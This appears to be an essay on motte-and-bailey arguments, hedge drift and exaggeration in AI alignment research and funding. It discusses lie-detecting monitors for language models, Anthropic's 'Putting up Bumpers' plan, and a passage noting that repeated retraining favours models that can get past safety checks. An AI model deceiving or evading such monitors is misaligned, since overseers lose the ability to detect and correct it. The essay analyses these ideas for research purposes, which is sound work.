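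The first group studies the failures and concludes that its monitor works only when a model has settled on the true answer before it starts writing, whereas the larger model often works out the answer as it writes. If that is right, the monitor should again catch about 90% of lies when the larger model has to answer simple questions in one word. It should also start missing lies in the *small* model when the questions take several steps. Neither prediction follows from the original claim. If both hold up, a company could start using the monitor to check short factual answers, which would have been reckless when people knew only that it sometimes failed. The group would then have a narrower claim than it started with, but a better understanding of when the monitor works. If the predictions fail, the narrower claim is wrong, but the group has still given others a fair way to test it.

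The second group says its monitor works on models that "represent truth in the right way". Its only way to tell whether a model does this is to see whether the monitor works, so a model that defeats the monitor doesn't count against the claim. This is a retreat, because the group has removed a way for its claim to be wrong without predicting anything.

A retreat in this sense can be honest, since a researcher who openly admits an error may also make no new predictions. The test measures only what the narrower claim adds to knowledge, so failing it doesn't show that anyone misled a funder.

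The test can also give the wrong answer if a critic applies it too soon. The first group might need a year to work out what its narrower claim predicts. Lakatos knew that a degenerating programme could recover, and he thought scientists could reasonably stay with one as long as they did not deny its poor record. Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard with no time limit doesn't forbid anything. This is a good objection if Lakatos was trying to tell scientists when to give up. It is weaker against the requirement not to deny a poor record, because a proponent can meet or break that requirement without waiting for later results.

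### Stating the uncertainty

The main reply to this defence is that people can state their uncertainty. In *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, Beth tells Alfonso plainly that nobody can yet aim a rocket at the Moon. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, MIRI wrote of its own work that the understanding of alignment was at the "what is calculus?" stage. A funder who read that would know roughly what they were paying for.

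An exchange between two people sympathetic to exploratory work shows that researchers can make clear how tentative their claims are without hindering that work much. Later in the month when Shimi published his essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed judging alignment research partly by whether it contained a compelling insight. Shimi objected that this would stop many productive mistakes before they could develop. In the discussion under *Intuitions about solving hard problems* (Ngo, 2022), Ngo suggested that part of the problem might be communication, because readers often couldn't tell whether a researcher meant "I have an insight that could plausibly solve alignment" or "I have made very little progress, but this is the best direction I've got". Shimi agreed that people should say the second if that was what they meant.

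Ngo added that he would be happy if all his post did was make a lot of people reply that they had always meant the second, more modest claim. Someone retreating to the motte would say almost the same thing, but Ngo was right to welcome this reply. If people keep saying so in public, new researchers will stop treating a tentative idea as a promising solution. Ngo was particularly concerned about newcomers, who read this research online and tend to idealize established researchers.

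He also gave an example from his own writing, a short disclaimer in which he called his proposed techniques "speculative brainstorming" and said he was not confident in any of them as research directions. Ngo wanted proponents to say which part of a proposal addressed the main difficulty. In the same discussion, the researcher Eric Drexler saw a difficulty with this because he thought alignment was an engineering task, and engineers usually succeed by improving and combining many parts. If he is right, an honest proponent may be unable to point to one decisive insight, but she can still say which parts she has and what she is assuming about the rest.

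Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay on the company's alignment blog, does this for an entire plan. The title refers to the barriers that keep bowling balls out of the gutters. Developers would train a model as well as current methods allow, then check it in several largely independent ways, such as examining its internal activity and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If a check raised an alarm, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. They would keep monitoring the model after release. The plan is for early AGI, meaning systems roughly as capable as human experts in at least some important fields.

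The author states the hypothesis behind the plan in two parts. The first is that the warning signs are fairly likely to stop after a reasonably small number of rounds. The second is that, if they do stop, the model is very likely to be aligned. The author writes "We are not certain of this hypothesis", and goes on to separate the main assumption from three further claims that would make the plan a top priority. It is then fairly easy to work out what would happen if each one were false:

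| Claim | If it is false |
|---|---|
| Some known technique would probably reveal dangerous misalignment before it caused irrecoverable harm | A dangerous model may pass every check |
| Ordinary training could plausibly produce a misaligned model | The extra checks may be unnecessary |
| Existing techniques can probably align these systems, at least in ideal conditions | The warning signs may keep coming however often developers retrain |
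| Theory is unlikely to show soon whether a particular attempt will succeed | Developers might do better to put the theory first |

The essay is bold in tone. In the summary, the author promises that people can solve the problem of catching and fixing misalignment even if they can't solve alignment. The author also thinks this work could almost entirely remove the risk of unknowingly putting misaligned systems of about human-expert level in a position to do severe harm, and ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs. A hurried recruit might remember only the promise, but the author states its conditions in the same document, rather than only in reply to critics, and includes a section on limitations. That section explains that each round of retraining slightly favours models that can get past the checks. With excellent versions of all the checks, developers might be able to run thousands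 of rounds safely, but with only two or three checks, a handful of rounds could be enough to cause a failure.

The plan still leaves some room for retreat, because phrases such as "fairly likely" and "reasonably small" have no numbers attached. The author also says the plan will probably stop working for substantially superhuman systems, and admits that it is not trivial to tell when developers have reached that point. If a model passed every check and then did serious harm, Anthropic could respond that the model had been too capable for the plan to cover. Unless its own tests had put the model over that limit beforehand, this response would only protect the plan from being proved wrong.

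Not every researcher could write a list like this one. The bumpers plan relies mostly on existing methods, while a theorist in Beth's position may not know enough to name the hypotheses her work depends on. The defence still excuses her for being unable to define the goal or describe the route, and for changing her mind about both, but not for hiding that inability from a funder, since she could admit it in a sentence. Similarly, people who say that nobody yet knows how to write a good scaling policy could put that in the policy.

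Researchers can keep using a word like "safe" loosely with colleagues who know the experiments, but in a grant application they should say which meaning they have evidence for.

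## The view that groups and retelling produce the shift

The strong and modest versions of a claim often come from different people. For example, one researcher might tell a podcast audience that interpretability, the study of models' internal computations, will make superintelligence safe, while another tells a reviewer that it has revealed a few interesting things about a small model. Each may have made the same claim to every audience for years, but an outsider who thinks of both as "interpretability people" will think the field makes large promises and then denies having made them. On this view, much of what critics call motte-and-bailey appears only when they combine many people's statements, or when claims lose their qualifications in retelling.

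### Three groups under one name

In *Against accusing people of motte and bailey*, Kaj Sotala describes the problem using three groups. Group A always makes and defends a sensible claim, while group B always makes and defends an extreme one. Only group C does what the critic complains of, making the extreme claim but falling back on the sensible one whenever someone objects.

Suppose a critic tells a member of group A that her field's modest statements are just a motte. She can point to years of papers in which she claimed only a result about small models. The critic responds with real examples of people in group C retreating to that same result. Her papers don't help her, because people in group C make modest statements too. If members of both groups are equally likely to give the modest answer when challenged, hearing it shouldn't change anyone's estimate of which group she is in.

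What she says when nobody is challenging her is better evidence. If her talks and grant applications are as modest as her replies to reviewers, she probably isn't in group C. But Sotala saw that a determined critic can dismiss this evidence too, by supposing that the groups have divided up the work. He mentions the youth organisations of Finnish political parties, which often make more radical claims than the parties themselves. He thinks this is probably partly deliberate and partly because young people are more radical. Outsiders can't tell how much is deliberate, which helps a party that wants to deny it.

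By this point no evidence could count against the critic's charge, which is the weakness Boudry found in astrologers' excuses. The critic treats the accused person's modest statements as the motte, and if she never makes strong ones, the critic assumes that someone else is making them. Sotala warns that people who make the accusation may be putting themselves in a position where they can never change their minds, though he doesn't say that they should never make it.

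### Mob and Bailey

The pseudonymous writer Screwtape named the innocent version of this pattern in *Mob and Bailey*. In an invented conversation, Amy asks Bob why he cares about tautologies, and he politely replies that they help him organise his thoughts. A few lines later he tells her to go soak her head. He concedes that people who like tautologies should use them more carefully, then calls their opponents idiots. Screwtape then repeats the conversation word for word but gives the rude lines to another speaker, Bella, which leaves Bob consistently reasonable and Bella consistently rude.

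This mistake is easy to make online. *Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation*, another forum post, gives the example of twelve people arguing on a social network. Six hold one of two slightly different strong claims, and six hold one of two slightly different modest ones. When a critic attacks a strong claim, the people who hold it may keep quiet while the moderates, who have a better answer, reply. Those who hold the strong claim start posting again once the critic has gone. The group then seems to have retreated to a modest claim and returned to the strong one, although nobody changed position.

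Screwtape advises picking one person, asking what that person believes, and arguing about that. A commenter objected that people sometimes need to address what a group does as a whole. Screwtape replied that anyone who wants an organisation to act differently still has to find the person who makes the decision.

Organisations do have such people, which limits how far the defence can go. In another of Screwtape's scenes, the president of a tautology club disrupts a class and spray-paints the club's slogan on the professor. A university official complains to the vice-president, who talks about how well other members behave. This may be true, but it doesn't address the complaint. An AI company would be in a similar position if its chief executive promised that a method would make superintelligence safe and its researchers defended only a result about small models. The researchers may be blameless,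 but if the company raised money on the promise, someone there should be able to say whether it still stands.

### When the modest claim is the one people want

Critics can also be wrong about which claim a person cares about. Effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use some of their money and time to do as much good as possible, often faces accusations of making motte-and-bailey arguments. Some critics think its real view is an extreme utilitarianism that should govern every decision in life. When effective altruists say they only want doing good efficiently to be one of a person's projects, these critics accuse them of retreating. But most people don't do even that much, and many effective altruists would be very pleased if they did. In Shackel's metaphor, the motte is the part of the castle where nobody wants to live, so a modest claim isn't a motte if its proponent mainly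 wants people to accept it and act on it.

It helps to ask whether the proponent would be satisfied if everyone accepted the modest claim, and whether her recommendations make sense without the strong one. Suppose a researcher asks a company to run a lie detector on a small customer-service model. She may hope that the detector will one day work on superintelligence, but her recommendation doesn't rely on it. If she asks for ten years of funding on the same evidence, that request probably does. The second question is usually more informative, because a critic can check what she asked for, whereas anyone can say they would be satisfied.

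### Disowning the strong claim in public

Shackel argues that critics can treat a doctrine's declared adherents as a group, in reply to people who say that different adherents made the two claims. On the Practical Ethics blog in 2014, he described believers who advance the bailey "under the cover provided by others who defend the Motte". These believers never need to retreat, because the moderates make the doctrine look respectable.

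Shackel's reply works only if people have declared that they hold the same doctrine. Researchers who sign a joint plan have done so, but those who work on interpretability have only chosen the same subject and may disagree about nearly everything it will achieve. Even when people share a doctrine, the reply justifies criticising the doctrine, not each adherent's honesty. A critic can fairly ask a moderate why she signed a plan that makes stronger claims than she believes, but the moderate may have a good answer.

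One way to test whether moderates are providing cover is to see whether they will disown the strong claim in public. Two commenters on Sotala's post suggested versions of this test. One didn't expect moderates to volunteer criticism of their allies, but did expect them to admit, when challenged, that some allies say crazy things, and to stop glossing over it. This commenter was suspicious of moderates who benefit a lot from extremists they never criticise, and compared the arrangement to "good cop, bad cop". The other, Viliam, imagined someone who insists that his group doesn't believe a claim but refuses to say on the group's own channel that it is false, then shares the claim when another member posts it the next day.

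A moderate who tells a critic in a comment thread that lie detection won't be enough to make superintelligence safe risks nothing as long as the funder never reads it. Saying the same thing in a report to the funder would be much better evidence. A refusal to say it is harder to interpret, because a junior researcher may have good reasons not to contradict the head of her lab in public, and nobody has time to correct every exaggeration others make about a popular idea. Viliam also accepted that a critic might believe his personal denial and still think that his group held the view, so the test can clear only individuals.

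### Hedge drift

A claim can also get stronger without anyone holding two versions of it. A scientist publishes a result with qualifications, a journalist repeats it with fewer, and a reader passes on the headline. An earlier forum post, which *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* quotes at length, calls this *hedge drift*. The lost hedges include words like "slightly", modelling assumptions, and limits on where a result applies.

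Suppose a paper reports that a monitor catches most lies, with three hedges: the model was small, the researchers planted the lies, and nobody had trained the model to evade the monitor. Four people then retell the result in turn, in a company blog post, a newsletter, a podcast and a funder's internal memo. If each hedge has an independent 0.7 probability of surviving each retelling, it survives all four with probability 0.7⁴, or about 24%. All three hedges survive with probability 0.24³, or about 1.4%, and there is a 44% chance that none survives.

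Real retellers are unlikely to treat each hedge independently, because someone who cuts one to save space will often cut the rest. If the three hedges were always kept or cut together, all of them would survive 24% of the time instead of 1.4%, but the funder would still usually read an unqualified claim. If she then asked the researchers when their monitor would make models safe, they could truthfully say they had never promised this, and she might well think they were backing down.

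The post that coined the term is more critical of authors than this example suggests. Its author suspects that some people want their hedges to drift, because others then spread the strong claim while they themselves need to defend only the modest one. This is harder to notice than switching between the two claims. The author adds that even people who don't want this drift should expect it, and that if it is fairly easy to prevent, doing nothing comes close to intellectual dishonesty.

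Prevention may not be simple, however, because a scientist who chooses a cautious title over a bold one loses attention while everyone else benefits. If only the most careful scientists did this, journalists might ignore them and report on the careless ones, leaving the public worse informed. How much authors are to blame therefore depends partly on whether caution really reduces the attention they get, and on who removes the hedges.

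### Where exaggeration enters

The best evidence on both questions comes from health research. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities had issued in 2011, with the scientific papers behind them and 668 news stories about them. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper. For example, a paper might say that drinking wine "is associated with" cancer, while the news said that wine causes it. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration, and in each case the news was much more likely to exaggerate if the press release already had:

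| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it when the release did | News stories that contained it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger causal claims from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Claims about humans from non-human studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Multiplying these rates by the number of stories in each group suggests that roughly 70% of the news stories with inflated causal claims followed a press release that had already inflated them. So the hedges often disappeared before any journalist was involved. Scientists usually help draft university press releases and approve the final text, and those who did can't blame others for distorting their work. Sumner and colleagues concluded that scientists must bear most of the responsibility.

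The study could not show that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Some papers may be easy to exaggerate, so press officers and journalists might overstate them independently. The baseline also favored scientists, because it counted a paper as accurate even if it already contained exaggeration.

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015. They found much the same pattern for causal claims, which news stories inflated 82% of the time when the release had done so and 16% when it had not. The result for non-human studies also replicated, but the result for advice did not. They thought their definition of exaggerated advice might be at fault, because it would include a sensible warning added by a press officer, such as not to eat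 too much chocolate.

Neither study found clear evidence that exaggeration attracted more coverage. In the 2011 sample, 57% of releases with inflated causal claims got into the news, against 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Caveats didn't seem to put journalists off either. Bratton and colleagues also describe an experiment in which neither a stronger causal claim nor a caveat appeared to affect which releases trainee journalists chose. But they cite a Dutch study of 129 releases in which exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to be picked up. Caution in health news therefore probably reduces coverage less than many scientists fear, though it may reduce it somewhat, and funders could respond differently from journalists.

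Institutions also seem able to reduce exaggeration. The share of press releases that made claims about humans from non-human studies fell from 36% to 21% in the later sample. Bratton and colleagues think this is probably because many of the universities had publicly agreed to mention animal research in their releases. According to *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, inflated causal claims fell from 28% of relevant releases in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after Sumner and colleagues published their findings. That fall may have been chance, since the confidence intervals overlap.

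Nobody has done a comparable count for alignment research, where the first retelling is often the researcher's own post or interview. That makes it harder to blame a press office for what the retelling leaves out.

### The October 2025 dispute

In autumn 2025, people argued about what two short texts on superintelligence would lead to. One was the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which holds that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* describes the fear that accepting this would commit people to much more. They might have to accept that Yudkowsky's way of thinking about the problem was exactly right, or later, perhaps at the urging of other campaigners, support a huge and opaque regulator that held back technology without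 solving anything. The thesis is an odd motte because it is controversial, and it is modest only in that it doesn't recommend a policy.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agreed that it would be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supported it. People summarised the one-sentence statement in very different ways. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) called it a ban in the headline and included a condition only in the article. A signatory's blog post, *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, called it a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he had signed it and that it was not a call to pause at this time. He also reported that Sriram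 Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had called it a "Stop AI" letter.

The institute's own press release contained two of these readings. The version now on its website, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "experts want to ban it", and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, as saying "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Each man gave his own view, so this is not the contradiction it would be if one person had said both, and readers could compare both views with the full text of the statement in the same release. To accuse the institute of a motte-and-bailey, a critic would need to show that it relied on Russell's description when challenged and on Tegmark's the rest of the time.

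The release does seem to contain some hedge drift and, as in the health studies, the claim was strengthened before it reached a journalist. The release reports a poll in which only 5% of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development, and 64% thought that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Tegmark said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He probably counted everyone who had not chosen the status quo, which could include people who were undecided.

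Dean Ball, the policy writer who expected a demand for a global monopoly, also had a more specific objection. According to Mowshowitz, Ball said that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", but that he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply declared that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He worried about a prohibition that would last until the technology was proven safe, because he couldn't see how research would proceed under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, replied that he imagined the conditions were a compromise to appeal to people like Ball.

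Both reactions make sense. The conditions weaken the prohibition, since they allow it to end. But they also make it sound more like a working policy, in which somebody has to decide what counts as consensus and stop people from building superintelligence in the meantime. Ball could ignore a moral declaration more easily than a proposed system of control. A qualification that reassures one reader can therefore alarm another, and people may disagree about which version of a claim is more modest.

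Scott Alexander and Tegmark both defended agreeing on the principle before working out a policy. Tegmark pointed out that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before they had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour were far easier to put into practice. Tegmark's comparison shows that a vague demand can be sincere, but a signatory can't infer from it what policy will follow.

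Some supporters did want more than the statement proposed. In the forum comments on *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a signatory said that the statement should have prohibited AGI as well. Someone replied that they wanted this too, but that there probably wasn't enough agreement yet and that it wasn't the purpose of this statement. Ball could reasonably cite this exchange as evidence that some people saw the statement as a first step. But it isn't evidence of what Russell wanted, and both commenters were open about their aims.

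*Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* offers no complete solution, but suggests that people who seek agreement on a simple statement should generally make their stronger position clear. They should also put some effort into stopping the statement from being used to support claims that go beyond it. In return, people who agree with the statement but fear its political consequences should give them some, but not unlimited, leeway.

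A coalition can't easily follow this advice, because its members want different things and a more detailed text would lose signatures. Individual members still can. A signatory could write that she supports the prohibition, would also support an international inspection agency, and would oppose giving any institution a monopoly on the technology. Ball would then know which part of his prediction applied to her.

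Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, later published a stronger position. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, which gave critics a specific date to dispute. Kokotajlo had said in 2025 that the statement was not a detailed policy proposal and that much work remained, so he was not returning to a claim he had denied, though Ball might still see the new position as the kind of sequel he had expected.

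## Whether funding rewards the strong claim

The case against the monitor group assumed that its hypothetical funder would have paid much less for the modest claim. If real funders behave the same way, researchers have a reason to promise too much and retreat later. But a strong claim may gain them little if funders expect inflated promises and discount them.

A funder might give more money to people who make strong claims, because people with better ideas tend to make them, and still discount every proposal for exaggeration. Showing that bold proposals win more grants therefore doesn't show that exaggeration fools funders.

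### What a retreat has to cost

A small model with made-up numbers shows how the incentive works. Suppose a grant is worth 100 to a research group, and a strong claim wins it with probability 0.40 and a modest claim with probability 0.15. Critics challenge the strong claim with probability 0.30, whether or not it wins the grant, and never challenge the modest one. If the group loses *c* when it is challenged, the strong claim is worth 40 − 0.30*c* on average, and the modest claim is worth 15.

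| Cost of a challenge | Value of the strong claim | Value of the modest claim |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 34 | 15 |
| 83 | 15 | 15 |
| 100 | 10 | 15 |

In the bottom row, a group that critics catch out loses as much as the grant was worth, perhaps because its reputation suffers, so the modest claim is the better choice. In the top row, the group can retreat after an awkward exchange with a reviewer, and the strong claim is worth more than twice as much as the modest one. The two claims are worth the same when 40 − 0.30*c* = 15, which gives *c* = 25/0.30, or about 83. The modest claim is therefore better only if the group would lose more than four-fifths of the grant's value when challenged.

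More critics make little difference when the penalty for retreating is small. If the penalty is 20 and critics challenge every strong claim, the strong claim is still worth 40 − 20 = 20, compared with 15 for the modest claim. If a challenge carries a penalty of 100, the modest claim is worth more once critics challenge strong claims more than a quarter of the time. The funder can also change the result by being harder to impress. With a retreat penalty of 20 and the original rate of challenge, the funder would have to cut the strong claim's chance of winning from 0.40 to 0.21 to make the two claims worth the same.

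The break-even figure depends heavily on who gets challenged. Critics may ignore failed proposals and look only at funded projects. The probability that the group wins and is then challenged is 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12, so the break-even cost rises to 25/0.12, or about 208, which is more than twice the value of the grant. But a group that applies for many grants has more to lose. If news of a retreat removed the advantage of making strong claims in later applications, the group would lose up to 25 each time, and four such applications could be enough to make the first exaggeration a net loss on average.

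The model doesn't assume that researchers are dishonest. The payoffs are the same however much a researcher is at fault, so a group that sincerely overrates its own work will win more grants than an equally good group that doesn't. The most doubtful part of the model is the gap between 0.40 and 0.15, because an experienced funder might not reward strong claims so generously.

### A funder who expects exaggeration

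Economists' standard model of a listener who knows that the speaker has a reason to exaggerate comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. Such messages are usually called "cheap talk", meaning that they are free to send and the receiver can't check them. The paper shows that if the two want somewhat different decisions, the sender can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies.

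Wolitzky (2024) works through the simplest version in *Lecture 4*, and it fits a grant application quite well. Let θ be the merit of an agenda, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Only the researcher knows θ. The funder chooses a level of funding *a* and wants it to match the merit, so its loss is (θ − *a*)². The researcher wants a bit more than the merit justifies, so her loss is (θ + *b* − *a*)², where *b* is her bias.

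Suppose that *b* is 0.1 and the funder believes any exact number it hears. A researcher whose agenda has merit 0.5 would like funding of 0.6, so she reports 0.6. Once the funder learns to subtract 0.1, the researcher has a reason to report 0.7. The funder can't rely on exact reports, because she always gains by exaggerating slightly more than it corrects for.

A rougher report can survive. Let the researcher say only "low" or "high", with a boundary at *x*. The funder hears "low", infers that the merit is somewhere between 0 and *x*, and funds the midpoint, *x*/2. On hearing "high" it funds (1 + *x*)/2. For this to be stable, a researcher exactly at the boundary must not care which message she sends, so the funding she wants, *x* + *b*, has to lie halfway between the two levels on offer:

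*x* + *b* = ½ × [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2] = (2*x* + 1)/4

Multiplying by 4 gives 4*x* + 4*b* = 2*x* + 1, so *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*. The boundary has to be above zero, so two messages work only if *b* is below 1/4.

With *b* = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3, and the funder gives 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A researcher with merit 0.25 wants 0.35. She truthfully says "low", because exaggerating would get her 0.65, which is further from what she wants than 0.15 is. A researcher with merit 0.35 wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so she says "high".

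More messages are possible when the bias is smaller. In this version of the model, each range has to be wider than the one below it by 4*b*. With *b* = 0.1 the difference is 0.4, so the two ranges are 0.3 and 0.7 wide and there is no room for a third. A bias of 0.02 allows five ranges. Once the bias reaches 1/4, the researcher's messages carry no information, and the funder does best to ignore them and fund everyone at 0.5.

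The funder in this model knows that "high" covers everything from 0.3 to 1, and it correctly takes the average for that range to be 0.65. Across all agendas, it gives an average of 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.5, which equals the average merit, so researchers as a group gain nothing from wanting to exaggerate. They would even prefer to be able to convey more information. Without communication, the funder's expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, and the two messages reduce it to about 0.031. The researcher's expected loss is the funder's plus *b*² in both cases, so it falls by the same amount.

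Individual researchers do gain or lose. Someone with merit 0.35 gets the same 0.65 as someone with merit 0.95, who can't prove that she deserves more. A careful newcomer who describes her good agenda in modest terms gets even less if the funder takes her for a "low", so she may have to use the same inflated language as everyone else to get a fair hearing.

The model also suggests an innocent reason for vague claims, which is that a researcher may not be believed if they say anything much more precise than "This approach could matter a great deal." The funder understands this vague message correctly, whereas the driver who hints at a bribe wants different officers to understand different things.

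How far this applies to alignment depends on whether funders know roughly how biased researchers are and how good agendas usually are, since they need both to discount correctly. An experienced programme officer may know this, but a new donor or a legislator probably doesn't. A funder who took every number literally would overpay by *b* each time.

Cheap talk is also an extreme case. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places it at the opposite end of a continuum from models in which the listener can verify statements, so that speakers may withhold information but can't lie. A single proposal can contain both verifiable and unverifiable claims. The funder can check the monitor's error rate on a small model by asking for the data, but nobody can yet check whether the monitor will make models safe by 2030. Most strong claims about alignment can't yet be verified either.

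Wolitzky adds a complication for researchers who say different things to funders and critics. A sender tempted to overstate to one listener and understate to another may be able to tell the truth credibly if both hear the same message, because the two temptations offset each other. But making everything public can also backfire, because a researcher who would speak frankly to a funder who shares her aims might say nothing useful once a third party with very different aims is listening.

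### What applicants write

Academics believe that exaggeration helps win funding. *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2017) draws on interviews with 50 academics in the UK and Australia about impact statements, the descriptions of expected social and economic benefit that research councils required in grant applications. The interviewees came from two research-intensive universities and worked in fields ranging from the arts to the physical sciences, according to The Conversation's *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research*. Some had reviewed impact statements as well as written them.

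Many described embellishing these statements, especially when their research had no obvious use. One UK professor said of such a claim, "Would I believe it? No, would it help me get the money – yes." Others objected to calling this lying. An Australian lecturer described it as telling a good story about how the work might fit into a bigger picture. The UK councils allowed applicants to explain why a project had no route to practical impact, but expected this to be rare.

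Academics may still be wrong about what funders reward. Chubb and Watermeyer (2016) acknowledged in *Impact sensationalism*, a blog post about their study, that there was little evidence of how much impact statements could affect funding decisions. Their interviewees disagreed about whether impact decided how they assessed a grant. Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, said that a small number of proposals did go too far, but that expert reviewers could tell what was plausible. If he was right, some applicants were exaggerating against their scruples without improving their chances. The interviews are good evidence that researchers believe exaggeration is rewarded and act on that belief, but much weaker evidence that funders actually reward it.

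Applicants' language has also become more promotional. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, examined 901,717 abstracts of projects that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1985 and 2020. They compared how often adjectives appeared in the first and last years, read examples in context, and picked out 139 that writers often used for promotion, where deleting the word or replacing it with a neutral one would lose no information. Of these, 130 became more common, and the share of abstracts with at least one rose from 72% to 97%.

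Millar and colleagues point out that this growth doesn't show that promotional words help win funding, because they had no unsuccessful applications for comparison. Applicants might have been copying the language of the NIH, which tells reviewers to score "innovation" and "significance". Promotional words also lose force when everyone uses them. By 2020 "novel" appeared in 36% of the abstracts, and Millar and colleagues suggest that it may be coming to mean no more than "new", which is roughly what one would expect if readers were discounting it.

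### What wins grants

Testing whether promotional applications do better requires looking at rejected applications as well as funded ones. Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, using 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder of science, and 2,649 NIH and 561 National Science Foundation proposals from one US university. They calculated what percentage of each proposal's text consisted of the same 139 promotional words.

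In a typical Novo Nordisk proposal, 1% of the words were promotional, or about one every four sentences. After adjusting for factors such as the applicant's publications, earlier grants, age and field, Peng and colleagues estimated that the chance of funding was 11% for proposals with the fewest promotional words, about 15% for the typical proposal and 21% for those with the most. The pattern was similar for the American proposals.

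Suppose the wording caused the whole difference. Replacing 0.40 and 0.15 with 0.21 and 0.11 in the retreat-cost model reduces the gain from a strong claim to 10 and lowers the break-even cost of a challenge from about 83 to about 33. If a retreat cost 20, the strong claim would still be worth more than the modest one, but by a much smaller margin (15 against 11).

The wording probably didn't cause all of the difference in funding, because applicants with better projects may write about them more enthusiastically. Peng and colleagues found some support for this. Proposals with more promotional words tended to combine earlier research in more unusual ways, which is a common measure of novelty. Among funded proposals, those with more promotional words led to papers in journals with higher citation rates. Peng and colleagues concluded that promotional language helps communicate the merits of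 good ideas.

That conclusion is less secure for two reasons. The Novo Nordisk reviewers did not favour novel proposals, so promotional words are unlikely to have won grants by drawing attention to novelty. Success with journals also isn't a fully independent measure of merit, because people who are good at promoting a proposal may also be good at promoting a paper. In *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023) examined almost 2.4 million journal abstracts from NIH-funded research and found that the same adjectives had become more common there, following a trend similar to that in the grant applications.

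Peng and colleagues also ran a computer experiment. When they replaced every promotional word with a neutral synonym, an algorithm rated about nine in ten of the American proposals as less positive in tone. This confirms that the words sound positive. Showing that they change funding decisions would require giving reviewers two versions of the same proposal and seeing which one they funded.

By contrast, *Is Blinded Review Enough?*, by Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray, found that the wording reviewers favoured did not predict more innovative results later. The study analysed proposals to the Gates Foundation, whose reviewers did not know who the applicants were. Reviewers gave higher scores to proposals that used certain "broad" words and lower scores to those with "narrow", topic-specific ones, so they seem to have rewarded style. This is not proof that vague promises score better than precise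 ones, because the "broad" and "narrow" labels came from statistical patterns in the text. According to ZME Science, "bacteria" counted as broad and "health" as narrow.

A more basic problem with all the word counts is that they don't measure how much anyone claimed. "This monitor will keep superintelligent systems under human control" contains none of the 139 promotional words, while "We propose a careful and detailed test of an important error rate in one small model" contains three. An alignment researcher could make the strongest claim in the field in flat prose, so the evidence from medical grants is more about the related habit of using promotional language than about making strong claims.

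### A funder that checked

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, then one of the few large funders interested in risks from advanced AI, examined MIRI's main alignment agenda very closely before deciding how large a grant to give MIRI. Under this agenda, called agent foundations, MIRI sought a mathematical theory of how a highly reliable AI system would reason. One typical problem was how such a system should assign probabilities to mathematical statements too hard for it to check.

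MIRI supplied five recent results it thought were particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, study them. It also commissioned reviews from eight outside academics. Daniel Dewey, a member of its staff, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda would make AI safer. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

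Reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper was a notable exception. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. It tentatively concluded that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks compared with other research it might support. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

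MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. MIRI said this before the review, so it wasn't an excuse invented after a bad result. But it meant that a poor review could count for very little against the agenda. Open Philanthropy took the point seriously and said it had found no compelling alternative way to judge MIRI's progress.

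It then decided against $1.5 million a year for two years and recommended $500,000 for the coming year. So it discounted the claim but still paid a large sum. That September, MIRI (2016) described the grant as its largest to date.

Most of Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for funding MIRI had little to do with whether the agenda would work as described. It wanted more people studying the problem and a wider variety of approaches. It gave MIRI credit for explaining the value alignment problem early and in detail, and for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. It also hoped MIRI's newer research on machine learning would turn out better.

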